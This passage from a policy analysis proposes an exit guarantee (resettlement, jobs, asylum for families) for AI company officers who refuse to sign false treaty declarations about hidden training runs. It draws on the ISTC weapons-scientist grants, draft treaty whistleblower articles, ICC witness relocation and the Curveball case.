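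The Center paid wages directly into each scientist's bank account, so the institute never handled them. Senior scientists got $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian earned about $4. The institute received at most 10% of a project's cost for heating, electricity and other overheads. In return, the scientists filled in timesheets and the institute sent quarterly reports. The Center's staff visited each project at least once to look at the work and interview people confidentially, and American military auditors rechecked a sample of projects.

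By 2011 the Center had spent over $850 million to fund more than 2,700 projects and about 76,000 scientists, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. That comes to about $11,000 per scientist over 17 years.

### What the studies found

At the Pentagon's request, a committee of ten specialists assessed the Center after its first two years. They visited or met people from 13 institutes and talked to about 100 scientists. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the Center had met its main aim of giving weapons scientists civilian work. The Center had paid around 12,500 people, usually for about half their time. At Arzamas-16, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, the grants covered half the time of some 1,200 of the roughly 20,000 staff.

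The committee also found that only 7% of the scientists the Center supported had worked on chemical or biological weapons, which it thought far too few given the danger. It warned that the Center could not by itself prevent determined espionage. The committee's evidence came largely from grateful scientists and from directors who hoped for more grants, so it is better evidence that the Center delivered useful work than that it stopped anyone from selling secrets.

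Five years later the GAO reviewed 35 projects at nine Russian and Ukrainian institutes, which had received $7.4 million from the United States. Some of the projects belonged to the Center and others to its smaller sister organisation in Kyiv. The GAO's staff read the files, questioned scientists and watched monitors at work. They found that both centres were following their own rules. The worst violation that staff at the Kyiv centre could recall was by a scientist who had claimed pay for days he spent in hospital and had given the money back.

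Monitoring was weak because it covered only paid project hours. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000. Three-quarters of them worked 100 days or fewer on the projects that year, and only 207 worked 200 days or more. The agreements didn't stop them from spending the rest of the year on nuclear weapons, and auditors had no right to ask whether they did. Institutes also got 20 to 35 days' notice before a visit.

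Unlike those two studies, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) covers what scientists would do if a country like Iran offered them a job. Deborah Ball, an analyst at an American weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes in 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iraq, Iran, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among people who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who hadn't, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Ball. Scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing to go than the others.

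With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't prove that the grants changed anyone's mind. Scientists who speak English and have friends in Western laboratories are more likely to win Western grants, and they may be less interested in working in North Korea anyway. It would be fairer to compare grant recipients with people who applied and were refused, but those people made up only 12% of the sample, or about 72 people, and Ball's summary groups them with people who never applied. The nuclear ministry also kept the survey out of its institutes, so the results exclude many of the people the Center most wanted to reach. All the answers were about a hypothetical job. Some scientists may have been too embarrassed to admit interest, and some who said they would consider North Korea might never have gone.

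A different programme provides better evidence on cause and effect. Soon after the Soviet collapse, the financier George Soros funded grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, each worth about a year's salary. A formula decided who was eligible, so *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) compares scientists who just qualified with otherwise very similar ones who just missed out. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cut-off and made them significantly more likely to stay in science. The recipients were basic researchers rather than weapons designers, and staying in science is not the same as refusing a job in Iran. But the study shows that a modest, well-timed payment can change the careers of scientists who would otherwise face poverty.

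### Short grants and lasting jobs

The main criticism of the Center is that it gave people temporary work without creating civilian careers for them. The political scientist Sharon Weiner argues in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* that American programmes drifted from redirection towards "engagement", meaning short research projects that kept scientists in touch with the West. Engagement was easier to arrange and to count. Officials could tell Congress that the programmes had engaged tens of thousands of experts, but they never created more than a few thousand jobs.

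Weiner adds that engagement favoured the wrong people. Older scientists who had lost their livelihoods were the most likely to sell their knowledge, but younger scientists, many of whom expected to stay in weapons laboratories, were better suited to research with foreigners. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told The Moscow Times that by supporting weapons institutes the Center had probably undone whatever good it did. Officials at Russian and Ukrainian laboratories had told the GAO in 2007 that foreign grants helped them keep staff who might otherwise have emigrated to the West.

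Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, replied that the money had been a lifeline in the 1990s for people who might have become desperate enough to sell their services. The National Research Council had also pointed out that the Center never aimed to move every scientist into full-time civilian work. Glenn Schweitzer, who wrote a history of the Center, blames the donors for treating Russia as a charity case long after it had recovered, according to the Wilson Center's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*.

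Both sides seem right about different periods. The grants probably helped in the mid-1990s, when a few thousand dollars could support a family, and mattered much less by 2005. How much proliferation they prevented is harder to say. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, observed that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. If so many could leave weapons work without going to Iran, some of the Center's scientists would presumably have stayed loyal without a grant.

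Nobody followed the scientists for long enough to find out whether they stayed in peaceful work. A 2004 White House budget review, *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, rated the State Department's programme "moderately effective" but said it needed to do more to show that they did. The review also records that American officials were then designing a similar programme for Iraq's weapons scientists. Inspectors had left Baghdad about a year earlier without taking any of those scientists abroad.

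### When a government withdraws

President Medvedev signed a decree in August 2010 to take Russia out of the Center. Russian officials thought it had done its job, and the security services had long suspected it of helping foreigners to spy. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation*, and the headquarters moved to Astana in Kazakhstan. The Center still exists, but much of its recent work has been training in nuclear and biological safety, some of it in southern Africa.

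Donors can leave too. In January 2026 the Trump administration ordered the United States to withdraw from the Kyiv centre, which had spent more than $470 million on nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026). Only four months earlier, American representatives had attended a meeting that approved $16.2 million for the year. In the centre's early years, the United States had supplied 72% of its project money.

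If donors supported resettled officers year by year, any new administration could stop the money, including one that wanted better relations with the home state. That is another reason for donors to put the money in a fund at the start, on terms that don't let them take it back.

### Why the Center could not have helped the officer

The Center needed Russia's permission for almost everything it did. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, and the State Department could not reach their scientists. Foreigners most wanted to meet these scientists because Russia had never been open about their work. A government hiding a training run would have the same reason to keep the people working on it away from any programme that needed its approval.

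The Center was also dealing with poverty. It could offer a physicist five times the average wage to stay in the country and do harmless work. The AI officer is already well paid, and a higher salary wouldn't stop officials from making veiled threats about the officer's daughter. A job abroad will probably pay less than the current one. The limited evidence that grants worked in Russia therefore doesn't show how many officers would take a pay cut to avoid signing.

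The Center also tried to keep people where they were. The Russian government already seemed to allow very little emigration from Arzamas-16, so the grants and the exit controls worked towards the same end. An exit guarantee has to help people leave. The closest American precedent is the 1992 visa law for Soviet scientists, which offered residence but no job.

Two of the Center's methods would still be useful. One is paying the individual instead of the employer. If the verification body paid part of each signatory's salary into an account abroad, the company could no longer cut off the officer's whole income for refusing to sign. Some evidence suggests that independence from the company affects what people report. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors.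 When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. However, the experiment changed several things at once, and a factory owner is much less frightening than a security service. Independent pay would therefore help most against a company that wanted to cheat on its own initiative.

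The other is an existing international organisation with staff, a budget and the legal power to pay people. Iraqi scientists in 2002 had no such employer. There would also be far fewer AI officers than the Center's 76,000 scientists. The resettlement fund described earlier needs about $2.7 million per household, roughly 240 times what the Center spent on each scientist. But even if all 50 signatories across ten developers left, the total would be $135 million, less than a sixth of what the Center spent.

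### Replacing the salary and the shares

An officer's salary is fairly easy to replace. A compliance lead on $300,000 in California keeps about $200,000 after tax. A senior specialist at an international body such as the IAEA earns roughly $150,000, usually tax free. Covering the difference for ten years would cost a host about $500,000 per officer. The gap would be much wider for someone like OpenAI's head of preparedness, whose advertised salary was $555,000.

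Replacing the officers' shares would be the expensive part. If an officer holds $10 million in company shares and cash, close to the estimate for a typical Anthropic employee, and has moved $2 million abroad, refusing to sign would cost them the other $8 million. Reimbursing all 50 signatories for that loss would take $400 million, and few parliaments would approve it when most voters earn less than the officer's old bonus.

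A partial payment could still make a large difference. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same to a person. On that assumption, falling from $10 million to $2 million is a loss of ln 5, and a payment that brings the officer back up to $4 million restores ln 2. The share of the loss restored is therefore

ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43

So a quarter of the money makes up for over two-fifths of the loss. The first million or two matters most because it buys a house and pays for the daughter's degree. After that, the host gets less for each extra dollar.

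Preventing the officer from losing the money would be cheaper still. The treaty could require developers to pay officers who sign declarations partly in cash, into an account abroad that they can draw on after leaving the post, whatever they signed. The company would bear the cost, and the home state couldn't freeze the account. A government that planned to comply would have little to lose by agreeing, though it might dislike the money going abroad.

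Cash would also remove a conflict of interest. An officer with $8 million in shares has a reason to sign a false declaration even if nobody threatens them, because exposing the hidden run could make the share price collapse. The fall would also reduce colleagues' savings, which they might find harder to forgive than the disclosure itself. If a host compensates officers for lost shares, it should use the price from before the disclosure, or the officers who reveal the most serious violations will get the least.

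### What the officer may still work on

A head of training who leaves may not be free to do the same job elsewhere. Chinese law lets a company bar senior staff from working for competitors for up to two years if it pays them during that time. California does not enforce such bans on employees. A Chinese company would struggle to enforce one in a foreign court against an officer who had fled, but a multinational with offices in China might still decide not to hire the officer.

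Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle. If the officer joined a rival developer, the home state would say that the guarantee was a way to take its talent and steal its models, and this time it might be right. The officer's former company could also sue over trade secrets, whatever the employment contract allows. A treaty can protect disclosures to inspectors, but extending that protection to disclosures to a competitor would be unwise.

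The treaty might forbid the officer's old work. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence, including the design of more efficient AI chips. Under terms like these, a specialist in large training runs might have no legal work in their field in any member state. They could still apply machine learning to drug discovery or climate modelling, but would start with less experience than their colleagues.

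Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would also have members monitor the employment and whereabouts of researchers who used to work on restricted topics. This makes sense as a way to prevent secret projects, but if the home state could see the records, it would have an up-to-date list of where its former officers lived and worked. Officers who left under a guarantee would need an exemption, or a separate file that only a few people could open.

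Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly in AI. If an expert's knowledge loses half its value every *h* years, the fraction left after *t* years is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

If *h* is one year for someone who designs training runs, a two-year ban on working in the field leaves a quarter of the value. It leaves about three-quarters if *h* is five years, as it might be for someone who knows how companies keep logs and prepare declarations. These half-lives are guesses, but the first is probably shorter. The head of training could have demanded a very high salary on the day they left but may be hard to find a job for three years later, while the compliance officer's knowledge keeps a modest value for longer.

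A job offer that depends on current expertise would therefore be least reliable for the people treaty inspectors most want to hear from. The host should pay for retraining and let the officer start it while inspectors are still asking questions.

### Who could employ an officer

| Employer | Likely pay | Advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification body | Around $150,000, usually tax free | Can use what the officer knows about declarations | The home state may be a member |
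| National AI security institute | Up to about £145,000 in Britain | Close to the officer's technical work | Nationality and security clearance |
| University | Often below $150,000 | The officer can publish and retrain | Few permanent posts |
| AI company in another country | Could match the old salary | Keeps skills current | Trade secrets and treaty limits |

A verification body is the obvious employer. It needs people who know how a company might hide a training run, and a former compliance officer could assess a suspicious declaration better than most inspectors. It should not assign officers to inspect their old company, because the home state would dismiss anything they found.

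But the home state would probably belong to the organisation and help fund it. The UN kept Roselyn Akombe on despite Kenya's demands, but Kenya is not a superpower. In 1952 and 1953 the UN dismissed American employees who had refused to tell US investigators whether they had been communists. The UN's staff tribunal awarded compensation to 11 of them, but they did not get their jobs back. In 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had no right to withhold the money. An officer's contract with a verification body should therefore promise a large payment if the organisation dismisses them under pressure from a member state.

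International jobs can also be short. The IAEA normally limits its professional staff to seven years, partly to bring in fresh expertise and people from more countries. A 45-year-old officer hired on those terms would be looking for work again at 52. The body could exempt these officers from the limit, since there would be few of them.

National AI security institutes, which governments set up to test advanced models, would suit the officers' technical skills. Britain's has advertised jobs at up to about £145,000. But its staff generally need security clearance, which usually requires several years of residence in Britain, and most American federal jobs are open only to citizens. An officer newly arrived from a rival power would struggle to meet either condition. The institutes could offer work that needs no secret information, such as designing tests for published models, until the officer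 qualifies for more. Working for a host government would also make it easier for the home state to call the officer a spy.

AI companies abroad can pay the most, and some officers will want to work for one. The guarantee should allow this without depending on those companies. A company that promised jobs to a rival's officers in advance would have a commercial interest in their leaving, and it might withdraw the offer if it wanted to sell its products in their country.

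Officers shouldn't lose their whole stipend when they take a job, whoever employs them. If a household gets $100,000 a year and loses a dollar of it for every dollar earned, a university job at $90,000 leaves its income unchanged. If it loses only 50 cents, the same job raises its income to $145,000. Reducing the stipend gradually costs more than stopping it as soon as the officer finds work, but it makes the officer much more likely to look for work.

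### Fellowships for threatened scholars

Universities have long hired people in danger. After the Nazis began dismissing Jewish and dissident academics in 1933, American educators formed the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars. It paid part of a refugee's salary and a university paid the rest. About 6,000 people asked for help over the next 12 years, and the committee supported 335 of them. It preferred established scholars whom universities would want to keep, to avoid taking jobs from young Americans during the Depression.

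The Scholar Rescue Fund, which the Institute of International Education runs from New York, still offers a similar arrangement. The fund pays up to $25,000 for a one-year fellowship, expects the host university to match it, and lets scholars apply for a second year. Supporting all 50 signatories for two years would cost the fund $2.5 million. That is cheap, but even with the university's match, $50,000 a year is a sixth of what a compliance lead earns, and the fellowship may end just as the officer has settled in.

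Applicants to these schemes are also expected to have a record of academic work. A head of training with published papers would be a strong candidate. A compliance officer with a law degree and 15 years in company offices might not qualify, even though both face the same demand from officials.

Europe's recent offers to researchers in the United States show what it costs to attract people who have other options. In March 2025, after the Trump administration began cutting science budgets, Aix-Marseille University in France announced about €15 million to host around 15 researchers for three years, or about €330,000 per researcher a year for salary and research expenses. Nearly 300 people applied. In May, the European Commission promised €500 million over three years to make Europe more attractive to scientists.

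Some American scientists seem willing to leave the country. In a survey of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, 13% said their laboratories had lost people to other countries because of changes to that funding, according to ITIF, a Washington think tank. One departure from a large laboratory would count, so 13% is not the share of scientists who left. Those who left could keep their passports, families and professional reputations.

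Places in Europe are also scarce. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2026) lists programmes in France, Spain and elsewhere but describes research posts there as very competitive and money as short. At Aix-Marseille about one applicant in 20 could expect a place. Those odds are fine for a scientist who can stay in Boston if rejected, but an officer can't give up everything at home for them. The officer also can't wait the months that selection takes.

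A verification body could avoid both problems by selecting signatories when their company nominates them and signing an employment contract with each one then. The contract would specify the grade, salary and city but leave the starting date blank, and the officer could activate it by arriving. Anyone who needed time to retrain or recover could spend the first year on a university fellowship and still take the job afterwards. The body would need only a few spare posts in a normal year, but it might have to take on five people in the same week if a government put pressure on all five signatories at one company.

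## Drafting the guarantee: who qualifies, who promises and how claims are checked

An exit guarantee would include a job contract that starts when the officer arrives, but a treaty would also have to specify which officers qualify, which countries must take them in and who checks their claims. The fullest existing text is Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

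### What Article X promises

Article X protects "Covered Whistleblowers", people who in good faith give credible information about a violation to a member state or to the treaty's own bodies. Planned violations count, and so does falsifying a declaration, so an officer could qualify before anyone signs a false one. Besides providing asylum, travel documents and secure transit, the article cancels any contract term that stops whistleblowers from speaking. It defines retaliation broadly enough to include blacklisting and restricting someone's movement. The treaty's Executive Council can respond to retaliation by calling for sanctions or making the state give up AI hardware.

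An officer who leaves the form blank seems to fall outside Article X, because they have given nobody any information. Telling the verification body in one sentence that the declaration is false would probably be enough to qualify. But the officer may not be sure that it is false, or may fear that saying so would reveal a state secret. The treaty could close this gap by treating the refusal as information.

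The article covers relatives more broadly, perhaps by accident. It counts family members and "close associates" as Covered Whistleblowers if the disclosure puts them at risk, and then offers asylum to every Covered Whistleblower's family. Read literally, it covers an officer's brother if he is in danger, and the brother's wife and children too. It might also cover a colleague on the compliance team, which would ease the guilt that can stop an officer from leaving. A host state would want to know how far this eligibility extends.

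Several other gaps would matter to an officer with a Friday deadline. Members must offer "asylum or humanitarian protection", but humanitarian protection is temporary in many countries. No particular member has to accept anyone. A travel ban on everyone in the officer's job would not count as retaliation if it came before the disclosure. If another government complained about the officer's treatment, the home state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain its actions.

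The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and a surprise inspection needs its consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own company, even if the company's former head of training had reached Geneva and supplied the dates and address. The treaty version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, requires only a majority of the council, which would help only if the council had more than two members.

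Article X also contradicts itself about secrecy. It allows the CTB, the draft's verification body, to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but later requires the CTB to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese officer would have good reason to fear that Beijing would read their message. The drafters probably wanted to reassure two governments that don't trust each other, but the rule protecting identities has to take precedence.

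Scher and colleagues name several precedents. The IAEA's safeguards encourage people to report violations but don't protect informants from their own governments, and Article X is meant to add that protection. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. For admission to another country, the draft cites the CIA's hundred places, the 1992 law for Soviet scientists and the Refugee Convention, which may need a supplement to cover AI whistleblowers.

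The two American laws show that a country can make room for foreigners it wants, but no rival government ever agreed to them. The Refugee Convention is a better precedent in this respect. China joined it in 1982, and the United States accepted most of its terms in 1968, so both have already agreed that other countries may shelter their citizens from persecution.

### Older promises to informants

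Lawyers were drafting similar promises in the 1950s. In *World Peace Through World Law*, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a revised UN Charter with an inspection service to supervise disarmament. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it immediately, and no nation could penalise them for doing so. The plan left the General Assembly to make rules for rewarding informants and giving them and their families asylum, and to work out who would take them.

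The physicist Leo Szilard, who helped start the American atomic bomb project, argued in *On Disarmament* (1961) that even unlimited numbers of foreign inspectors could not find bombs that the Soviet government wanted to hide. He suggested that the American president tell citizens on television that it was their patriotic duty to look for hidden bombs in their own country. Anyone who disclosed a major violation would receive $1 million tax free (about $11 million today) and could take it abroad and live there with their family.

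Szilard had discussed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether Moscow would let its citizens report violations too. He thought Moscow would seriously consider the idea but was less sure it could make it work. Soviet citizens would struggle to believe that any agency had hidden bombs against the government's orders, so an invitation to report them might confuse people. An AI officer would have the same difficulty believing a promise from the home state, because that state is demanding the lie, so other governments have to make the promise.

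He also worried that people would stop looking if there was nothing to find. He proposed a game in which small committees would hide real bombs and the government would deposit a sealed description of each with an international commission, mixed in with envelopes containing blank paper. Citizens would win rewards for finding the bombs. Other countries could open, say, 50 envelopes at random to see how many bombs were still hidden, and so estimate how long a secret one would go undetected.

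A treaty could test the company officers who sign its declarations. Each year governments would order a few of them to sign false ones, leave a sealed record of each test with the verification body, and count the refusals. An officer who refused a real order could then claim to have thought it was a test. But officials can let an officer know that an order is real, and a veiled threat, such as asking after the officer's daughter, would probably be enough.

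The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention is more precise about asylum. Lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts drafted it in 1997 and revised it in 2007, and the revised text is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008). Under the convention, anyone who reports a violation and is in danger at home has a right of asylum in every other member state. The duty to report overrides secrecy laws and employment contracts, and governments cannot prosecute people for reporting.

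A separate clause bars employers from punishing anyone who has "opposed any practice as a suspected violation". That would cover an officer who refused to sign and said why, but would protect only their job. To get asylum, the officer would still have to report something. The asylum clause also doesn't mention relatives.

The convention also offers leniency to people who took part in a violation. They may escape punishment if they confess before the agency hears about the violation from another source, depending on how serious it was and whether the damage is reversible. This would encourage an officer to repudiate a false declaration early, while inspectors could still stop the training run. But if a company had coerced five signatories, four of them could lose their protection because the fifth confessed first.

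| Text | What the person must do | Family | Who takes them in | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Sohn | Report a violation | Yes | General Assembly to decide | General Assembly to decide |
| Szilard | Disclose a major violation | Free to leave too | Nobody in particular | $1 million |
| Model Convention (United Nations) | Report a violation and be in danger | Not mentioned | Every other member | Optional |
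| Article X (Scher and colleagues) | Give credible information in good faith | Yes, and close associates at risk | Members, none named | None |

No government has adopted any of these texts. They show what drafters thought reasonable, but not whether an informant would have believed them.

### Refusing, repudiating and running out of time

An exit guarantee could use a simpler test than any of these. An officer would qualify by telling the verification body that they refuse to sign a declaration, or that one they signed was false and compelled. The guarantee should also cover an officer whom the government replaces before the deadline, because a government that expects an officer to refuse will act before they can do so.

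Repudiating a false declaration needs a time limit. Otherwise an officer could sign false declarations for ten years and then retire abroad at other countries' expense. But if the limit ran from the date of signature, the home state could prevent repudiation by refusing permission to travel until the time was up. The limit could instead be 30 days from the officer's first meeting abroad after signing with the whole family present. If these meetings took place every three months, a false declaration would normally stand for no more than about four months.

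Officers who miss the time limit may have had a good reason, such as a father in hospital at home, and inspectors will still want to hear from them. Officers who come forward late should therefore keep the right to admission and safety but lose automatic immunity for the signatures they could have repudiated earlier.

### Protecting people who have no evidence

The Iraqi case showed why asylum shouldn't depend on having something new to reveal. For the same reason, an officer who refuses to sign shouldn't have to prove the declaration is false. The logs may be on a computer the officer can no longer use, and carrying copies through an airport could get the officer arrested.

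This rule has a cost, because a few officers might refuse to sign a true declaration in order to emigrate or to hurt their employer. Let *f* be the share of declarations that are false, *r* the chance that an officer refuses to sign a false one, and *u* the chance that an officer refuses to sign a true one. After one refusal, the chance that the declaration is false is

*fr* / (*fr* + (1 − *f*)*u*)

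An offer that is too attractive can make refusals much less informative. Suppose 5% of declarations are false and officers refuse a fifth of those. If they also refuse one in 500 true declarations, there is an 84% chance that a refused declaration is false. If a generous guarantee leads them to refuse one in 50 true declarations, that chance falls to 34%.

A second refusal at the same company would bring the chance back up to 84%, as long as the two officers hadn't planned it together. Even a 34% chance of finding a hidden training run is a good reason to inspect. Article X allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, so inspectors could act on these refusals even if two out of three inspections found nothing. But a refusal should lead only to an inspection, since sanctions on an innocent company would give every government a reason to leave the treaty.

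### Which relatives to include

The guarantee should cover at least the officer's spouse and children, with an age limit high enough to include children at university. Whether to cover parents and siblings is a harder question. The home state can threaten them too, but many won't want to leave, and some hosts will object to the numbers.

The best available figures on family size come from the International Criminal Court, which protects witnesses who are in danger. By September 2025 it had protected or relocated 137 people at risk and about 616 dependants, an estimate based on a historical average of 4.5 dependants for each protected person (International Criminal Court, 2025). AI officers may have smaller households than witnesses from rural Uganda, but a plan that allows for only a spouse and one child would probably be too small.

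Under the guarantee, the host could automatically admit the officer's spouse, children and anyone else living in the household. The officer would also name other close relatives in advance, and the host would admit them if the home state threatened or punished them. This would give the home state a reason to leave these relatives alone, since harassing them would qualify them for admission. But admission only helps relatives who can leave the country, and they may not get permission to travel.

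### What the Court learned about finding hosts

The International Criminal Court has no territory, so it has to ask member states to take in witnesses who can't go home. States can sign relocation agreements that set the terms in advance, but none has to. Argentina became the 18th to sign, after talks in 2016, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Argentina Signs Voluntary Agreements on Protection of Witnesses*. The Czech Republic signed in December 2022, and the International Criminal Court (2022) said the agreement would help protect "some of the witnesses".

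By September 2024 the total was 24, according to the International Criminal Court's *Report of the Court on Cooperation* (2024). The Court had been working for 22 years by then, and fewer than one in five of its 124 member states had signed. No state signed in the following year.

Fewer states host witnesses than the 24 agreements suggest. Various signatories have never received a witness, and the Court has asked them to take "even only one family per year". A senior court official told Journalists For Justice that the lack of places for witnesses was the most important bottleneck in the Court's work.

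All these states had joined a court that can't hold trials without witnesses, yet most still didn't offer to house any. An AI treaty would need fewer places, but offering one would be harder, because a host that takes in an American or Chinese officer could lose trade or military support, while one that takes in a witness against a militia leader risks little. A clause that merely encourages members to help would probably attract signatures but very few offers of housing.

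Hosts should therefore promise a fixed number of places before the treaty starts, and each officer should know which country has promised to take their family. One host isn't enough, because a new government might break the promise. With the odds from the Iraqi example, a 97% chance of getting out and a 90% chance of being admitted, one host gives the family only an 87% chance of both. A second, equally reliable host raises it to 96.0%, and a third to 96.9%, just above the 96.2% that an officer facing disaster would need.

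That assumes the three hosts decide independently, but Washington or Beijing could pressure all of them at once. Choosing countries that don't all depend on the same trading partner or ally would help. Issuing the family's residence permits in advance, as suggested for American officers, would also make the first host's promise harder to break.

### What 100 officers would cost

Suppose 20 developers each have five signatories. If all 100 officers left, each in a household of four including the officer, the hosts would have to admit 400 people. At the Court's average of 4.5 dependants per officer, they would have to admit 550. If every officer brought 42 relatives, the number that worried officials in the Iraqi case, the total would be 4,300.

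The earlier estimates total about $3.2 million per household, with about $2.7 million for the resettlement fund and about $500,000 to top up an officer's salary for ten years. More distant relatives would need less, because they could work under their own names and receive ordinary refugee support. Britain has paid local councils £20,520 (about $27,000) over five years for each refugee they resettle, though this excludes most health and welfare costs.

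| | Household of 4 | Court's average | 42 relatives each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People admitted if all 100 officers leave | 400 | 550 | 4,300 |
| Cost per officer | $3.2 million | $3.2 million | $4.3 million |
| Cost if all 100 leave | $320 million | $324 million | $425 million |
| Cost if 10 leave | $32 million | $32 million | $43 million |

Admitting far more relatives raises the cost by only about a third, so a government that objects to 42 relatives probably has political reasons rather than financial ones. Bodyguards for anyone in serious danger and compensation for lost shares would cost extra.

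The assumption that one officer in ten leaves is a guess. The number of people covered will also grow, because officers who have left their posts can still repudiate what they signed. If each officer serves for two years, 500 people will have held the 100 posts after a decade. If a tenth of them left with households of four, the cost would be $160 million over ten years.

Voluntary donations would be a poor way to pay for the guarantee, because an officer in danger can't wait for money to be raised. The International Criminal Court relies on donations for its special fund for relocating witnesses, and it reported that a similar fund, which pays for families to visit poor detainees, received only €45,772 in a year.

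Developers could pay instead, through a fee for each officer they nominate. A fee of $320,000 would cover the cost if one officer in ten left, and the member states could promise to make up any shortfall. Collecting the fee at nomination would prevent a company from withholding it after an officer refuses to sign. Companies in every member state would pay the same fee, which is a reply to the objection a home state might raise that its companies were paying for people to flee.

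### Registration before anyone needs help

An officer who had to apply for the guarantee would be telling the government that they expected to refuse. Registration should therefore be automatic for every signatory in every member state, with no way to opt out. At the first family meeting abroad, the verification body could record who is in the household, take fingerprints and photographs, and issue travel documents.

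The officer should leave that meeting knowing an address to go to, a telephone number that someone always answers, and a phrase that activates the guarantee, so they would not need to carry any papers home. If the officer could only say the phrase from an airport in Dubai, the host could start work on the rest.

The home state will already know the signatories' names, but the register would also contain their hosts, their relatives and perhaps their future addresses. Hackers are likely to target it. The International Criminal Court detected a sophisticated cyberattack in June 2025, the second against it in two years. Each host should keep the details of only the families it has promised to take, preferably on paper, so that one break-in can't expose everyone.

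### Curveball and the incentive to invent

Curveball was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories for making germ weapons. The Germans sent the Americans the substance of what he said, which filled nearly 100 reports, but would not let them question him. Only one American official is known to have met him before the Iraq war.

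On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, described the mobile laboratories to the Security Council. Three days later, UN inspectors visited the site where Curveball said the trucks went in and out, and found a wall blocking the route they would have needed. The invasion began the following month, and investigators later concluded that Curveball had made the story up.

Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had lied and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam. If that is true, asylum was not his only motive, and perhaps not the main one. An AI officer might similarly invent a hidden training run because they hate their government, or because they think all advanced AI is so dangerous that a false alarm would do some good.

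Separate offices should decide whether the officer can stay and judge the officer's evidence. A protection office would check only that the person was a registered officer who had refused to sign a declaration or had repudiated one, which might take an hour. It would then house the family regardless of how the inspectors judged the evidence. Officers who already have a house and an income have less reason to exaggerate what they know.

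Inspectors would assess the evidence separately. They would have to meet the officer themselves, which the Americans mostly failed to do with Curveball, and ask for checkable details, such as how much electricity the run used. They should also visit the site before any government makes the accusation in public, because in Iraq a single visit exposed Curveball's lie, but only after Powell's speech.

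The host can give officers who are already safe a reason to speak up by making part of their stipend depend on attending interviews and answering questions, whatever their answers. An officer who says they never saw the logs should receive as much as one who gives a full account of the hidden run.

Extra rewards for valuable information would spoil this arrangement. The Model Convention at least puts them in a separate clause, which is in brackets because its drafters disagreed about them. Scher and colleagues note that paying whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to defect. A large reward could still help find a violation that no signing officer knows about, so a treaty might offer one to engineers or electricians. Officers who sign declarations will often already know about a violation, and they mostly need protection.

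If inspectors prove that an officer deliberately lied, the host could cut the stipend and prosecute the officer, but it should not send them back to a government that now regards them as a traitor. Otherwise, honest officers would fear that the company would delete the evidence, the inspectors would find nothing, and the host would deport the whole family.

### Does the guarantee recruit spies?

A home state that intends to obey the treaty could still have serious objections. From its point of view, foreign governments are offering houses, salaries and new passports to people who know its most valuable secrets, on condition that they talk. The United States ran its Cold War defector programmes partly to obtain such secrets, so citing the CIA's hundred places as a precedent for Article X makes the suspicion more reasonable.

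The home state could also lose people it can't easily replace. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who ran an AI research laboratory at Amazon and estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power needed to develop a leading model. If the treaty requires heads of training to sign, its 100 officers could include a good share of that group. The guarantee might give a rival an easy way to recruit several of them.

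Such a government could respond by tightening exit controls on everyone around the officers. The treaty might protect the signatories' right to travel, but their deputies and junior engineers could lose their passports because of a promise that doesn't cover them. Or the government could refuse to join, and a treaty that bound only the United States or only China would have little purpose.

The last risk can be set against the benefit. Suppose that, without the guarantee, a treaty has a 50% chance of attracting both countries and would then have a 60% chance of preventing hidden training runs. If the guarantee raises the second figure to 70%, it is worth including as long as the chance of both countries joining stays above

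50% × 60 / 70 ≈ 43%

So negotiators could accept a modest loss of support, but not a large one. If either government says firmly that it will never sign a treaty with this clause, negotiators should probably drop the clause.

Neutral hosts would best counter the charge of espionage. China would more easily accept an officer's move to Switzerland or Uruguay than to California, and the United States would more easily accept a move to either country than to Shanghai. But a small neutral country may be less able to stop foreign agents or resist threats, and the Court's experience suggests that few would volunteer. Other members could pay the costs and promise to share the losses from any economic retaliation.

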